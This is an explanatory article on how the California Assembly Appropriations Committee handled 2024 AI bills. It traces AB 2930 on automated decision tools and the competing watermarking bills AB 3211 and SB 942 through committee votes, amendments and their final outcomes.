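# The California Assembly Appropriations Committee and the AI bills of 2024 other than SB 1047

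## How the committee works and what it decided on AI bills in 2024

The Assembly Appropriations Committee is the fiscal committee of the California State Assembly, the legislature's lower house. It reviews what a bill would cost the state after the committees responsible for the bill's subject approve it and before the full Assembly votes. In 2024, the committee decided on about twenty bills related to artificial intelligence at two hearings. It took up Assembly bills on May 16 and Senate bills on August 15.

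The best known of the 2024 AI bills is SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, which the committee passed with amendments and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Four others also proposed broad rules: AB 2930 on automated decisions about people, AB 3211 and SB 942 on identifying AI-made content, and SB 896 on the state's own use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). The committee passed all four. SB 942 and SB 896 became law, while AB 2930 and AB 3211 passed the Assembly but stalled on the Senate floor on August 31, the last day of the session.

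### The path of a bill

A California bill starts in its author's house and is labeled AB if that is the Assembly or SB if it is the Senate. One or more policy committees examine its substance. If it costs money, it then goes to that house's Appropriations committee, and from there to the floor, where all members vote. The second house repeats the process with its own committees. If both houses agree on the text, the governor signs or vetoes it. According to California Globe, about 80% of bills go through the Appropriations committees, so most bills that pass both houses have gone through both the Assembly's and the Senate's.

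SB 1403, a bill from the same summer that was unrelated to AI, followed this route almost to the end, according to the tracking site LegiPlex. Senator Steven Bradford introduced it in February 2024 to create a California American Freedmen Affairs Agency as part of a reparations package. Two Senate policy committees approved it in April, the Senate Appropriations Committee released it on May 16 by 5 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it five days later, 30 to 7. In the Assembly, it cleared the Judiciary Committee in June and the Appropriations Committee on August 15. The bill had won all six of its votes when, on August 31, an Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file, the list for bills that will not come to a vote. It died there because the two-year session was over. AB 2930 and AB 3211 died the same way that day in the Senate.

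### The suspense file

The Assembly and Senate Appropriations committees each put costly bills on a list called the suspense file, rather than deciding on each one as it arrives. Each committee rules on its whole list at one hearing in May and another in August. CalMatters (2026) explains that this was meant to let lawmakers weigh proposals that cost money against each other. A bill that the committee does not release is "held in committee" (the official record also uses "held under submission") and does not advance.

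Press accounts often mix up which bills go on the suspense file. LAist's *California lawmakers kill crime bills, keep reparations proposals alive* (2024) and CalBike's *Inside the Black Box of Appropriations*, an explainer from a bicycle advocacy group, give the same thresholds for both committees, $50,000 from the state's General Fund or $150,000 from a special fund. Those thresholds come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, which also apply the $50,000 threshold to private funds. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set a single threshold of $150,000 in any fiscal year from any fund. A bill that would take $100,000 a year from the General Fund therefore goes on the Senate's suspense file but can stay off the Assembly's. Both sets of rules are from the session after the one covered here, but Capitol Weekly gives the same $150,000 figure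 for the Assembly.

The Assembly committee also generally sends to its suspense file, regardless of cost, any bill whose main purpose is to create a task force, commission, work group, pilot project, report or study. This matters for AI because legislators who are unsure what to do about a new technology tend to propose such measures.

Witnesses can speak when the committee first hears a bill, but the Assembly committee's rules limit that hearing to the bill's fiscal impact. The committee takes no testimony when it decides on the suspense file, and a bill's author need not attend. It can release a bill as it stands ("do pass") or with changes ("do pass as amended"). Many of the changes are author's amendments, which the bill's author has offered or accepted. Some plainly save money, such as a later start date. Others look more like policy changes. On August 15, for example, the committee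 amended SB 926, on sharing intimate images of people without their consent, to exempt minors. Fewer prosecutions would reduce costs, but that is unlikely to be why the change was proposed.

In the Assembly, bills that fall below the cost threshold and have no opposition can skip the suspense file and go straight to the floor, according to California Globe. Senate Rule 28.8 lets the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee send similar bills to the Senate floor. Any count of AI bills based on the suspense lists is therefore too low.

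### What "A roll call" means

The May list had 668 bills. Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat in her first year as chair, read out most of it herself, giving each bill's number, author, subject and outcome. There was no time to call the roll on each bill. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of that hearing, the committee took a motion and a second on the first bill it passed and then applied them to every later one. The committee's rules allow it to reuse an earlier roll call in the same way. Wicks announced the votes by saying a bill was out "on an A roll call", "on a B roll call" or "with Republicans not voting".

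Nobody at either hearing explained the code, but the official record gives part of it away. Wicks announced SB 1403 on a B roll call, and the record of that vote is 11 ayes and 3 noes. So B is a divided vote, almost certainly with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. The third formula explains itself. That leaves A for bills that both parties supported, a reading by elimination, though it fits the uncontroversial bills that got the label. (The transcripts often turn "a B roll call" into "AB roll call", as if it were the number of an Assembly bill. In May, Wicks stopped to correct herself on one item, saying "I meant b", which confirms what she was reading.)

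"Republicans not voting" does not necessarily mean opposition. The phrase appears mostly on amended bills, including several by Republicans (AB 1856 by Tri Ta, AB 2549 by James Gallagher and SB 778 by Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh). Wicks said in August that the amendment language would be online the following Monday, four days after the vote, so Republican members may have declined to vote on wording they had not seen. When they abstained on an unamended bill, as with AB 2602 on digital replicas of performers, their reason probably had more to do with the bill itself.

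In May, the committee held a separate roll call on AB 1999, which dealt with fixed charges on electricity bills and came up without a recommendation from the chair. The bill received two votes in favor and none against. It failed because silent members count as not voting, and two votes fell short of a majority of the committee.

### A year without money

The May hearing took place during a budget crisis. Wicks told the committee that the budget was the worst she had seen in her time in the Legislature and that "budgetary concerns were top of mind" in its decisions. In June, Newsom and the Legislature agreed on a budget that closed a $47 billion shortfall, LAist reported. Even after that deal, Wicks opened the August hearing by warning that money was still tight and that this affected which bills could move, according to CalMatters' transcript.

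In May, the committee sent 436 of the 668 bills to the floor, so a little over a third stopped there. In August, it held about 100 of some 313 Senate bills. On the same day, the Senate Appropriations Committee held 174 of 515 Assembly bills. Together, the two committees held 33% of these bills. The lobbyist Chris Micheli puts the average over the previous decade at 25%.

### The AI bills

The table combines the committee's results for the two hearings with the amendments and votes that the chair, or the member reading in her place, announced. The May results come from the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Unofficial Results* (2024), and the August results come from its *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File* (2024). The last column gives each bill's fate at the end of the 2024 session.

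| Bill | Subject | Committee's decision | Vote announced | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May 16** | | | | |
| AB 1831 | Child sexual abuse images made with AI | Do pass | A | Signed into law |
| AB 2355 | Disclosure of AI use in political ads | Do pass | A | Signed into law |
| AB 2602 | Contracts for digital replicas of performers | Do pass | Republicans not voting | Signed into law |
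| AB 2652 | Working group on AI in education | Held in committee | None | Stopped |
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on online platforms | Do pass as amended: fewer parties can seek a court order; clearer line between content to block and content to label | Republicans not voting | Signed into law |
| AB 2839 | Deceptive political ads | Do pass | B | Signed into law |
| AB 2930 | Automated decision tools | Do pass as amended: staggered compliance for government agencies | B | Senate inactive file |
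| AB 3204 | Registry of "data digesters" | Held in committee | None | Stopped |
| AB 3211 | Provenance and watermarking standards | Do pass | A | Senate inactive file |
| **August 15** | | | | |
| SB 892 | State purchasing of automated decision systems | Do pass as amended: later start for a contracting moratorium | Republicans not voting | Vetoed |
| SB 893 | California AI Research Hub | Held in committee | None | Stopped |
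| SB 896 | State use of generative AI | Do pass as amended: narrower scope | Republicans not voting | Signed into law |
| SB 926 | Sharing intimate images, including AI-made ones | Do pass as amended: minors exempt | Republicans not voting | Signed into law |
| SB 933 | AI-generated child sexual abuse images | Held in committee | None | Stopped |
| SB 942 | AI transparency | Do pass as amended: later start, technical changes | Republicans not voting | Signed into law |
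| SB 1047 | Safety of frontier AI models | Do pass as amended: changed reporting and auditing duties, smaller public computing program | B | Vetoed |
| SB 1120 | AI in health insurers' reviews of treatment | Do pass | A | Signed into law |
| SB 1288 | Working group on AI in public schools | Do pass | A | Signed into law |

Which bills count as "AI bills" is partly a matter of judgment. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists 35 measures from the two-year session under that heading. Two of these, AB 1856 (another bill on intimate images) and SB 1220 (on phone operators' jobs in public benefit programs), are not in the table but also came off the suspense file with amendments. A third, SB 721, is listed there with a title about student housing, which was its subject when the Appropriations Committee held it in August.

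Four important AI bills became law without appearing on the May list. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, AB 1836 protects the likenesses of dead performers, AB 2885 gives state law a common definition of AI, and AB 3030 covers AI-written messages to patients.

The committee held four of the eighteen bills in the table, or 22%, compared with about a third of all the bills on its lists. This difference is too small to show that AI bills had an easier time, since two more holds would have closed it. The votes are more informative. At this stage AB 2930 and SB 1047 divided the parties, but AB 3211, which would have put duties on some of the largest technology companies, does not seem to have done so, since it passed the committee on an A roll call.

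### The four bills that stopped

Wicks gave no reason for holding any of the four bills and no cost figures. Three were presumably on the list because the committee expected each to cost the state at least $150,000 in some year. AB 2652 was a working-group bill, so it would have gone on the list regardless of cost.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 3204 as well as AB 2930. AB 3204 would have required data digesters, meaning businesses that use personal information to train AI, to register with the California Privacy Protection Agency and pay a fee. Fees can cover the cost of a registry, but they do not keep a bill off the Assembly's suspense file, because the threshold applies to spending from any fund. No other bill that year would have created such a register. AB 2013 partly overlaps with AB 3204 because it lets the public learn something about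 what went into a model, but it does not give the state a list of the companies that train on personal data.

SB 893, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have had state agencies set up a research hub to give researchers better access to government data and computing power. The most similar proposal in 2024 was CalCompute, a public computing cluster in SB 1047. The committee cut back the CalCompute provisions on the same day that it held SB 893, and Newsom later vetoed SB 1047, including what remained of them. Of the four bills' goals, SB 893's was the least met that year.

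Holding SB 933 in August made much less difference, because the committee had already passed AB 1831, which did the same thing, in May. Senator Aisha Wahab's SB 933 would have extended the laws against child sexual abuse images to images made with AI. The two bills had the same official title, "Crimes: child pornography".

Oddly, the committee held AB 2652, by Al Muratsuchi, in May but passed a similar bill, SB 1288 by Senator Josh Becker, three months later under the same chair. AB 2652 would have required the state's superintendent of schools to convene a working group on how schools use AI and how they should use it. SB 1288 also required the superintendent to convene a working group on AI in public schools, with guidance and a model policy to follow. The committee passed SB 1288 without amendments, on an A roll call, and Newsom signed it.

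Lack of money does not obviously explain the difference. Both bills called for the same department to set up the same kind of group, and Wicks said in August that the budget was still constrained. The state needs only one such group, and members may have known in May that Becker's bill was coming. The June budget deal may have made a small expense easier to accept, or SB 1288 may have cost less. Politics may also have played a part, since holding a bill also decides whose name goes on the law. The committee did not explain its decisions, so an outsider cannot tell which of these reasons applied.

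### Decisions without reasons

Critics of the suspense file usually complain about its secrecy. CalMatters (2025) called the procedure the Legislature's "most secretive and fast-paced biannual hearing", at which the chairs reject bills with little explanation. Micheli, who has spent years explaining the process, wrote in Capitol Weekly that the idea makes sense but that the choice of which bills leave the file is "often mysterious". CalBike called the process "seemingly undemocratic", and LAist described it as a notorious way to kill politically awkward bills. After his bill on the release of sexually violent predators failed at the August hearing, the Senate's Republican leader, Brian Jones, accused the Assembly's Democratic leaders of protecting those predators.

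In both 2024 hearings and again in 2025, Wicks, the chair, explained that there was no money and that good bills would have to wait. The two committees held 33% of bills in August 2024, compared with a ten-year average of 25%, and a bad budget plausibly explains the overall increase. In May the committee also held Wicks's own bill on ticket sellers, AB 2808.

The budget explains less well why one bill stopped and a similar one went through, and it cannot explain why the committees hold 25% of bills in an ordinary year. In May 2026, when the governor presented a rosier budget, the Assembly committee still held 169 of 637 bills, or about 27%. CalMatters reported that lawmakers were still rejecting most new programs that could not pay for themselves, so cost still mattered. But the committee stops about a quarter of its bills even in better years, so it is using the suspense file for more than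 managing budget shortages.

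## AB 2930: rules for automated decisions about people

AB 2930, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered software that scores or sorts people when an organization decides whether to hire them, rent to them, lend them money or release them before trial. It would have required its makers and users to check the software for discrimination. Users would also have had to tell people when the software played a part in a decision about them.

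Bauer-Kahan argued that bias already affects these decisions. "The difference with AI is that it's completely opaque," she told Contra Costa News. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) includes one of her examples, a hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The tool learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had realized that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Amazon's own specialists found the problem, which a woman with a low rating could hardly have detected from her rejection.

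Legislators amended the bill eight times, based on the versions listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The July 3 version best shows what Bauer-Kahan was trying to do, because it was the last before the Senate Appropriations Committee cut the bill down.

### What the bill covered

The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) defined a consequential decision as one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life. The decision also had to concern government benefits, government penalties, or the cost, terms or availability of something in one of thirteen listed fields. The fields included employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, financial services, voting and parts of the criminal justice system (pretrial risk assessments, sentencing and parole).

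The bill defined an automated decision tool as an AI system that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in it, meaning that the system could change the outcome. The bill had originally said "controlling factor". Labor and consumer groups objected that this wording would let an employer escape the rules by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Business groups complained that even "controlling" covered tools whose users made the real decision themselves. Bauer-Kahan sided with the labor and consumer groups and changed the wording in April.

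By July, AB 2930 defined algorithmic discrimination as a tool's contribution to discrimination that state or federal law already prohibited, whether by race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The bill therefore created duties to look for and prevent discrimination, but did not make any new kind of discrimination unlawful. Until June, the definition had used "unjustified" instead of "unlawful", which could have covered more.

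### One landlord, step by step

Suppose a property company with 80 employees buys a tool that scores rental applicants out of 100 using their income, credit history and eviction records. A manager looks at the score before accepting or rejecting each applicant. The bill applies because housing is on the list and the score can change the result.

Before offering the tool to landlords, the developer must write an impact assessment describing the tool's purpose, outputs, testing and risk of discrimination, and the personal data it processes. If the assessment finds that dismissed eviction cases are lowering Black applicants' scores, and this amounts to a "reasonable risk" of algorithmic discrimination, the developer may not sell the tool until it has mitigated the risk, perhaps by leaving those cases out. The developer must then give the landlord the results, along with documentation of the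 tool's intended uses, known limits and training data, and must repeat the assessment every year.

The landlord, as the deployer, would normally need to do its own assessment before using the tool. The bill waived this for a deployer that had the developer's paperwork and used the tool unmodified and as the developer intended. If the landlord began using the scores to set security deposits, a use the developer had not intended, the waiver would no longer apply. The text waived the assessment "before using" a tool, which leaves it unclear whether yearly assessments were still required afterward. The landlord would also have to put an employee in charge of compliance and publish a summary of the tools it uses.

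The bill required the landlord to notify the applicant before using the tool to score them. The notice had to explain in plain language what the tool measured, how it did so and how the score affected the decision, and it had to summarize the latest impact assessment. After the decision, the landlord had to explain the main factors behind it and let the applicant correct wrong data, such as an eviction that belonged to someone with the same name. The bill did not require the landlord to reconsider the application after a correction.

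An applicant could opt out and ask for a different process only if the decision rested solely on the tool's output and an alternative was technically feasible. In this example, a manager looks at each score, so the applicant has no right to opt out. If the company automatically rejected everyone who scored below 60, the applicant would have that right, provided an alternative was feasible.

Companies with fewer than 55 employees would not have had to do assessments or run a compliance program unless their tool had affected more than 999 people in the previous year. The exemption did not cover the notice, explanation and opt-out, so a landlord with five employees would still have had to provide them to applicants. An employer that scored résumés would have had to follow the same steps as the landlord.

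Several public bodies could enforce the bill, but individuals could not sue under it. The California Privacy Protection Agency could demand an impact assessment, which the company had to hand over within 30 days or face fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Each day of use counted as a separate violation. The Attorney General, local prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department could sue, but they had to give the company 45 days to fix a violation before seeking a court order to stop it. For violations involving discrimination, a court could add a penalty of $25,000 each. A fix ended the claim for a court order, but the text had no such provision for the penalty.

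### From AB 331 to the Assembly's vote

Bauer-Kahan had introduced a very similar bill, AB 331, on January 30, 2023, according to the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023). It passed two Assembly policy committees, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on the suspense file, as the committee's analysis of AB 2930 confirms. The same committee later passed AB 2930.

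AB 331 would have let individuals sue and would have required companies to send their assessments to the Civil Rights Department within 60 days of finishing them. AB 2930 dropped the private lawsuits and required companies to supply assessments only on request. Both changes made the bill easier for businesses to accept, and the second also reduced the department's paperwork. Either change may have helped the bill, and so may the committee's new chair, Wicks, who had already voted for it as a member of the Assembly's privacy committee.

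The table shows who did what in 2024. It draws on the history and committee analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024).

| Date | Who acted | Vote | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Assembly privacy committee | 8–3 | "Substantial" replaces "controlling" factor; developers may not release discriminatory tools |
| April 23 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–2 | Civil Rights Department may write regulations |
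| May 16 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–4 | State agencies comply in stages, by 2031 |
| May 21 | Full Assembly | 50–14 | None |
| June | Bauer-Kahan (author's amendments) | None | "Unlawful" replaces "unjustified"; fuller notices; privacy agency collects assessments |
| July 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–2 | Companies must disclose when they withhold trade secrets |
| August 15 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 4–2 | Employment only; government agencies removed; one enforcer |
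| August 28 | Full Senate | No recorded vote on the text | New definition of the tools; department may again request assessments |
| August 31 | Full Senate | None | Moved to the inactive file |

The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated in its May 8 analysis that AB 2930 could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. The courts alone expected to spend at least $12 million a year, and the Civil Rights Department might have needed tens of millions for investigators, lawyers and statisticians. Local agencies could have had to spend tens to hundreds of millions more a year, and the state probably would not have reimbursed them.

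Eight days later the committee passed the bill with one substantial change, which gave all state agencies until January 2031 to comply. They would list their existing tools by January 2026, and the Civil Rights Department would set a timetable by January 2027 that put the riskiest tools first. Private companies and local agencies got no extra time. The revised estimate still put the state's compliance cost at possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, so the amendment mostly postponed the expense. Yet on the same day the committee held AB 2652, the schools working-group bill, so it evidently gave less weight to a bill's total cost than to how much of that cost would fall in the next budget.

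All four votes against the bill in the committee came from Republicans, as did all fourteen on the Assembly floor.

### The Senate Appropriations Committee cuts the bill

For a hearing on August 5, the Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that the bill would cost local agencies tens of millions of dollars each per year, and perhaps billions in total. The Assembly committee had estimated hundreds of millions at most. Neither committee claimed to know the real figure, and the wide gap between their estimates suggests that nobody had counted the tools that cities and counties use. The courts and the privacy agency gave firmer numbers. The courts expected to pay $14.7 million in the first year and $13.3 million a year after that, and the privacy agency asked for seven permanent positions.

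On August 15 the committee released the bill from its suspense file with amendments that changed what it was. CalMatters' page reproduces the list:

- The committee deleted housing, education, health care, finance, criminal justice and the other fields from the definition of a consequential decision. Hiring, firing, pay, promotion and automated task allocation remained.
- It removed state and local agencies from the bill, along with the timetable that the Assembly Appropriations Committee had added in May.
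- It left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department, taking out the privacy agency, the Attorney General and local prosecutors.
- It deleted the duty to hand over assessments on request, and the fines for failing to do so.

Under the bill, the landlord in the example would no longer have had duties toward its tenants, but it would have had duties toward any job applicants it scored. The definition still mentioned government benefits and penalties, but this wording had little left to apply to because the bill no longer covered public agencies.

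The amendments saved money, mostly by exempting public agencies. Afterward, the committee's estimate listed only the Civil Rights Department's costs. Dropping private landlords, banks and hospitals saved the state only the cost of handling complaints about them in that department. The committee's list gives no reasons, but that part looks more like a policy decision than a budget decision.

The Senate reversed some of these changes on the floor. On August 28 it voted 31 to 9 to suspend Joint Rule 61, which sets legislative deadlines, and amended the bill again. The Civil Rights Department regained the power to request assessments, which companies would have had to supply within 30 days. A new term, "automated decision system", replaced "automated decision tool" and covered statistical models as well as AI, if they produced a simplified output such as a score or recommendation. The amendments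 also stated that the bill would not weaken workers' rights under other laws or union contracts. They did not restore housing or any of the other deleted fields.

### The objections and the answers to them

Business groups made the most objections. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that biased decisions are a problem whether a person or a machine makes them, and that existing law already prohibits discrimination. Google added that the bill would create one standard for human decisions and another for software. It asked Bauer-Kahan to replace "unjustified" with "unlawful" and "contributes to" with "results in". She made the first change but not the second. The best answer to the Chamber is that anti-discrimination law mostly takes effect after the harm, once someone suspects discrimination and complains. People can't easily suspect a tool they don't know about, and the assessments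 and notices were meant to address that.

A coalition of trade associations also feared that opposing lawyers would use the assessments against companies, and that several enforcers would interpret the law differently. The June amendments exempted assessments from public records requests, and the August 15 amendments left only one enforcer, though the coalition had wanted it to be the Attorney General. The Consumer Technology Association complained that the bill covered "any" tool regardless of risk. This is only partly fair, because the bill covered only tools that could change an important decision about someone's life, though it did not distinguish further among those tools.

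The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill for a different reason. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the group considered the bill a "one-size-fits all" answer to a problem that depends heavily on context. A test that works for a loan may be useless for a parole decision. The bill let companies adapt their safeguards to the use and to their own size, but it required the same type of assessment everywhere. Narrowing the bill to employment should have met much of this objection, but the foundation was still listed as an opponent on August 28.

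Staffing companies were on that list too, through the American Staffing Association and California Staffing Professionals. The legislative analyses name them without giving their arguments, but the bill would clearly have affected their business of matching applicants to jobs. Since June it had covered contractors and agents that make decisions for others. Even a small agency could easily screen more than 999 people in a year and lose its exemption. The waiver for unmodified tools would have reduced the requirements for agencies that bought their software. Still, the August 15 amendments exempted banks and insurers from most of the bill but left staffing firms fully covered.

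The California Privacy Protection Agency was concerned about duplication. Its *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) describes significant overlap between the bill and the agency's own draft regulations. The agency also told the Senate Appropriations Committee that Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that created it, allows only legislation that furthers the measure's purposes. Bauer-Kahan had added a declaration that the bill did so. The agency asked for the option of enforcing the whole law itself, but the committee removed the agency from the bill. This spared the agency the work the bill would have given it but left businesses facing two sets of rules.

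The Senate committee's staff also raised an objection unrelated to money, which is unusual in a fiscal analysis. They suggested that the bill might permit discrimination that was otherwise illegal, because a company could keep using a tool after "mitigating" the risk. This seems wrong, because under the bill's terms its remedies were in addition to those in existing law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had already concluded that complying with the bill would be no defense in a case under another law.

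### August 31

On the last day of the session, Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file. Umberg chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and had voted for the bill in July, so his request is poor evidence that he opposed it. He may have acted on Bauer-Kahan's behalf, as senators often do for Assembly bills they are presenting. The official record contains no reason for the request and no statement from her about the bill's end, so what follows is conjecture.

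The state constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so after the August 28 amendments both houses would have had to pass the bill on the last day of the session. The bill may also have lacked the votes. It needed 21 in the Senate, and the 31 senators who agreed to suspend the deadline had not promised to support it. On August 28 the Senate's analysis listed 30 organizations against the bill and 12 in favor. Microsoft and the human resources software company Workday, which had backed it in April, were no longer listed as supporters.

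Another possible explanation is that the bill's supporters no longer thought it worth passing. In Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a letter of April 3, worker, consumer and civil rights groups offered support only if Bauer-Kahan amended the bill. Among other changes, they wanted it to leave out the management of existing employees, because AI at work can cause harms other than discrimination and other laws apply there. Many of the groups came to support the bill after the June amendments, which strengthened the notices and added the explanation and the right to correct data. Consumer Reports welcomed these changes. The Senate Appropriations Committee then removed nearly everything except the employment provisions, and kept those on managing existing employees. This explanation is the most persuasive, and it fits what Bauer-Kahan did next.

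### AB 1018 and the regulations

In 2025 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018, another broad bill. StateScoop reported that it would cover housing, jobs, health care and credit, and that the Senate Appropriations Committee expected it to cost state and local agencies millions of dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes duties for both developers and deployers, as in AB 2930. This time the bill had outside sponsors, the Service Employees International Union California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action. Both had belonged to the coalition that was hesitant in April 2024.

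The votes were similar to the previous year's. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 on June 2, 2025, and that the Senate Appropriations Committee released it 5 to 2 on August 29. After further amendments on September 5, it awaited a full Senate vote, the stage at which AB 2930 had stopped.

SB 947, a separate bill on employment that a committee amended on May 14, 2026, would limit how employers use automated systems to discipline or fire workers and would give workers access to their own data (California Legislature, 2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors would enforce it.

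Two state bodies have also acted through regulations, which do not need a vote of the Legislature. The Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 1, 2025, explain how existing employment discrimination law applies to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. The privacy agency's regulations, which had overlapped with AB 2930, took effect on January 1, 2026. They give businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements on notice, opt-out and access to information about automated decisions. The privacy agency's regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law. They do not apply to a county that uses a scoring tool to decide who gets housing, which AB 2930 would have covered as written before August 15.

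## AB 3211 and SB 942: two bills on identifying AI-made content

AB 3211, by Buffy Wicks, and SB 942, by Josh Becker, both aimed to help people tell whether AI had made a picture, video or recording. Wicks's bill put duties on AI companies, large online platforms, and makers of cameras and recorders, while Becker's dealt only with AI companies.

*California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the three-step plan behind both bills. AI companies would label what their systems make as fake, cameras would label what they record as real, and platforms would show people the labels. AB 3211 covered all three steps, while SB 942 covered only the labeling of AI-made content. The bills overlapped and competed, since each would have given AI companies its own rules for marking the same pictures.

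Both bills relied on provenance data, which can be linked to a picture in several ways. Metadata is descriptive information stored in the file, such as the date and the name of the software. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture, such as in the brightness of certain pixels. A company can also store a digital fingerprint, a value calculated from the file, and recognize the file later by recalculating it. A detection tool reads the watermark or looks up the fingerprint.

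### The duties compared

The table compares the last version of AB 3211 (California Legislature, *California Digital Content Provenance Standards*, 2024) with SB 942 as Newsom signed it (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2024).

| | AB 3211 (August 23, 2024) | SB 942 (as signed) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies covered | Any whose public system can make realistic images, video or audio | Those whose system has over 1 million monthly visitors or users |
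| Hidden mark | Required: that the content is synthetic and who provided the system; time and altered parts if feasible | Required: company, system and version, time, unique identifier |
| Visible label from the AI company | No duty | Must offer users the option |
| Detection tool | Required; may be a third party's | Required, free of charge |
| Testing of the marks | Required, with reports to the state | No duty |
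| Large platforms | Must label content, including content of unknown provenance | No duty |
| Cameras and recorders | New devices must offer to mark recordings; updates for older ones if feasible | No duty |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise up to $25,000 | $5,000, with each day a separate violation |
| Enforcement | Department of Technology | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsels |
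| Start date | July 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |

AB 3211 would apply, for example, to a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge that someone makes with a popular image generator and posts on a large social network. The generator's owner would have to put data in the picture that identifies it as synthetic and names the company. The network would have to read that data and label the picture, and viewers could tap the label for details. The network would also add its own name and the date of posting.

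If the poster had first removed the provenance data, perhaps by taking a screenshot, the network would have had to label the picture as having unknown provenance. A genuine photograph from an old camera would have received the same label. Most photographs online would have had this label for the first few years, so it would not have told people much.

Under SB 942, the generator's owner must also embed a latent disclosure, a mark that software can read but people do not notice. The owner must offer the user a manifest disclosure, a label that people can see, but anyone who wants to fool others will decline it. The bill gives the network no duties, so a suspicious viewer has to guess which company's system made the picture, upload it to that company's detection tool, and try another company's if the guess was wrong. This is useful to a journalist or an investigator, but few people scrolling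 through a feed will do it.

### AB 3211 in the Assembly

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Wicks chaired, passed her bill, AB 3211, in nearly its strictest form. The April 18 version would have applied to AI companies from February 2025 and let the Department of Technology fine a violator $1 million or 5% of its annual global revenue, whichever was greater. The privacy committee's staff calculated that a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion, based on its 2023 revenue. They also doubted that the department, which mostly manages the state's own technology, was the right body to regulate private companies.

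The Appropriations Committee passed AB 3211 on May 16 without amending it. The California Legislature lists no amendments to the bill between April 18 and June 10. Wicks's position as committee chair may have helped, though she held another of her own bills at the same hearing.

The full Assembly passed AB 3211 on May 22 by 62 votes to 0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024). Eighteen members did not vote, most of them Republicans, so the bill had less bipartisan support than the vote count suggests. In each of the three Senate committees that heard the bill, two Republicans voted against it.

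The Senate Appropriations Committee put the cost to the Department of Technology at "tens of millions of dollars annually". The department's itemized request was for far less, $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year afterward, mainly for 12 permanent staff. The department warned that it might have to hire consultants instead, at two to three times the cost. Even tripling the staff costs would bring the total to about $7 million a year, so the committee's figure is hard to explain.

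### Whether the marks would work

The most serious objection was that people can remove the marks. The privacy committee's staff acknowledged in April that screenshots, file compression and editing programs can all strip a watermark. People can also forge one by feeding a real photograph into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the watermark, which makes the photograph look fake. At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), a coalition including the trade groups TechNet and NetChoice said that University of Maryland researchers had broken every watermarking method then available.

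Detection tools can make it easier to remove the marks that identify AI-made content. Someone can change a picture slightly, run it through the tool, and repeat until the tool no longer detects the mark. The final texts of both bills therefore let companies restrict access to their tools for security reasons.

Small pieces of content are also hard to watermark, because they have little room to hide a mark. The privacy committee's staff gave the example of marking a document by using the word "banana" ten times. Nobody would notice in a long report, but the repetition would be obvious in a paragraph of 100 words.

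Wicks replied that no system is perfect and that the bill would still make deception much harder. This is a fair answer for casual deception, because most people who pass on a fake picture did not make it and have no reason to strip its data. The bill would not do much to stop a determined forger, who could strip the data or use a system whose owner ignores California law.

TechNet and NetChoice also argued that nobody could watermark text. That was already out of date, since Google had announced in May that its SynthID system could, although rewriting the text can weaken the watermark. They argued more convincingly that a social network can mark what its own AI tools produce but cannot reliably detect what another company's tools have made.

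Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, had a different complaint. The original bill banned distributing open systems whose watermarking users could remove, which in practice meant all of them. The privacy committee removed that ban in April, but the June text still barred websites from hosting any model that did not apply a "maximally indelible" watermark. Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill*, a newsletter essay from before the August amendments, argued that this would outlaw almost every existing model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

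The essay also objected that the bill had no size threshold, so it covered a graduate student's model for predicting DNA sequences as well as a trillion-dollar company's chatbot. Developers would have had to keep a public database of fingerprints for any output that people might mistake for human work. The developer of an open model cannot do this, because it never sees what users make on their own computers.

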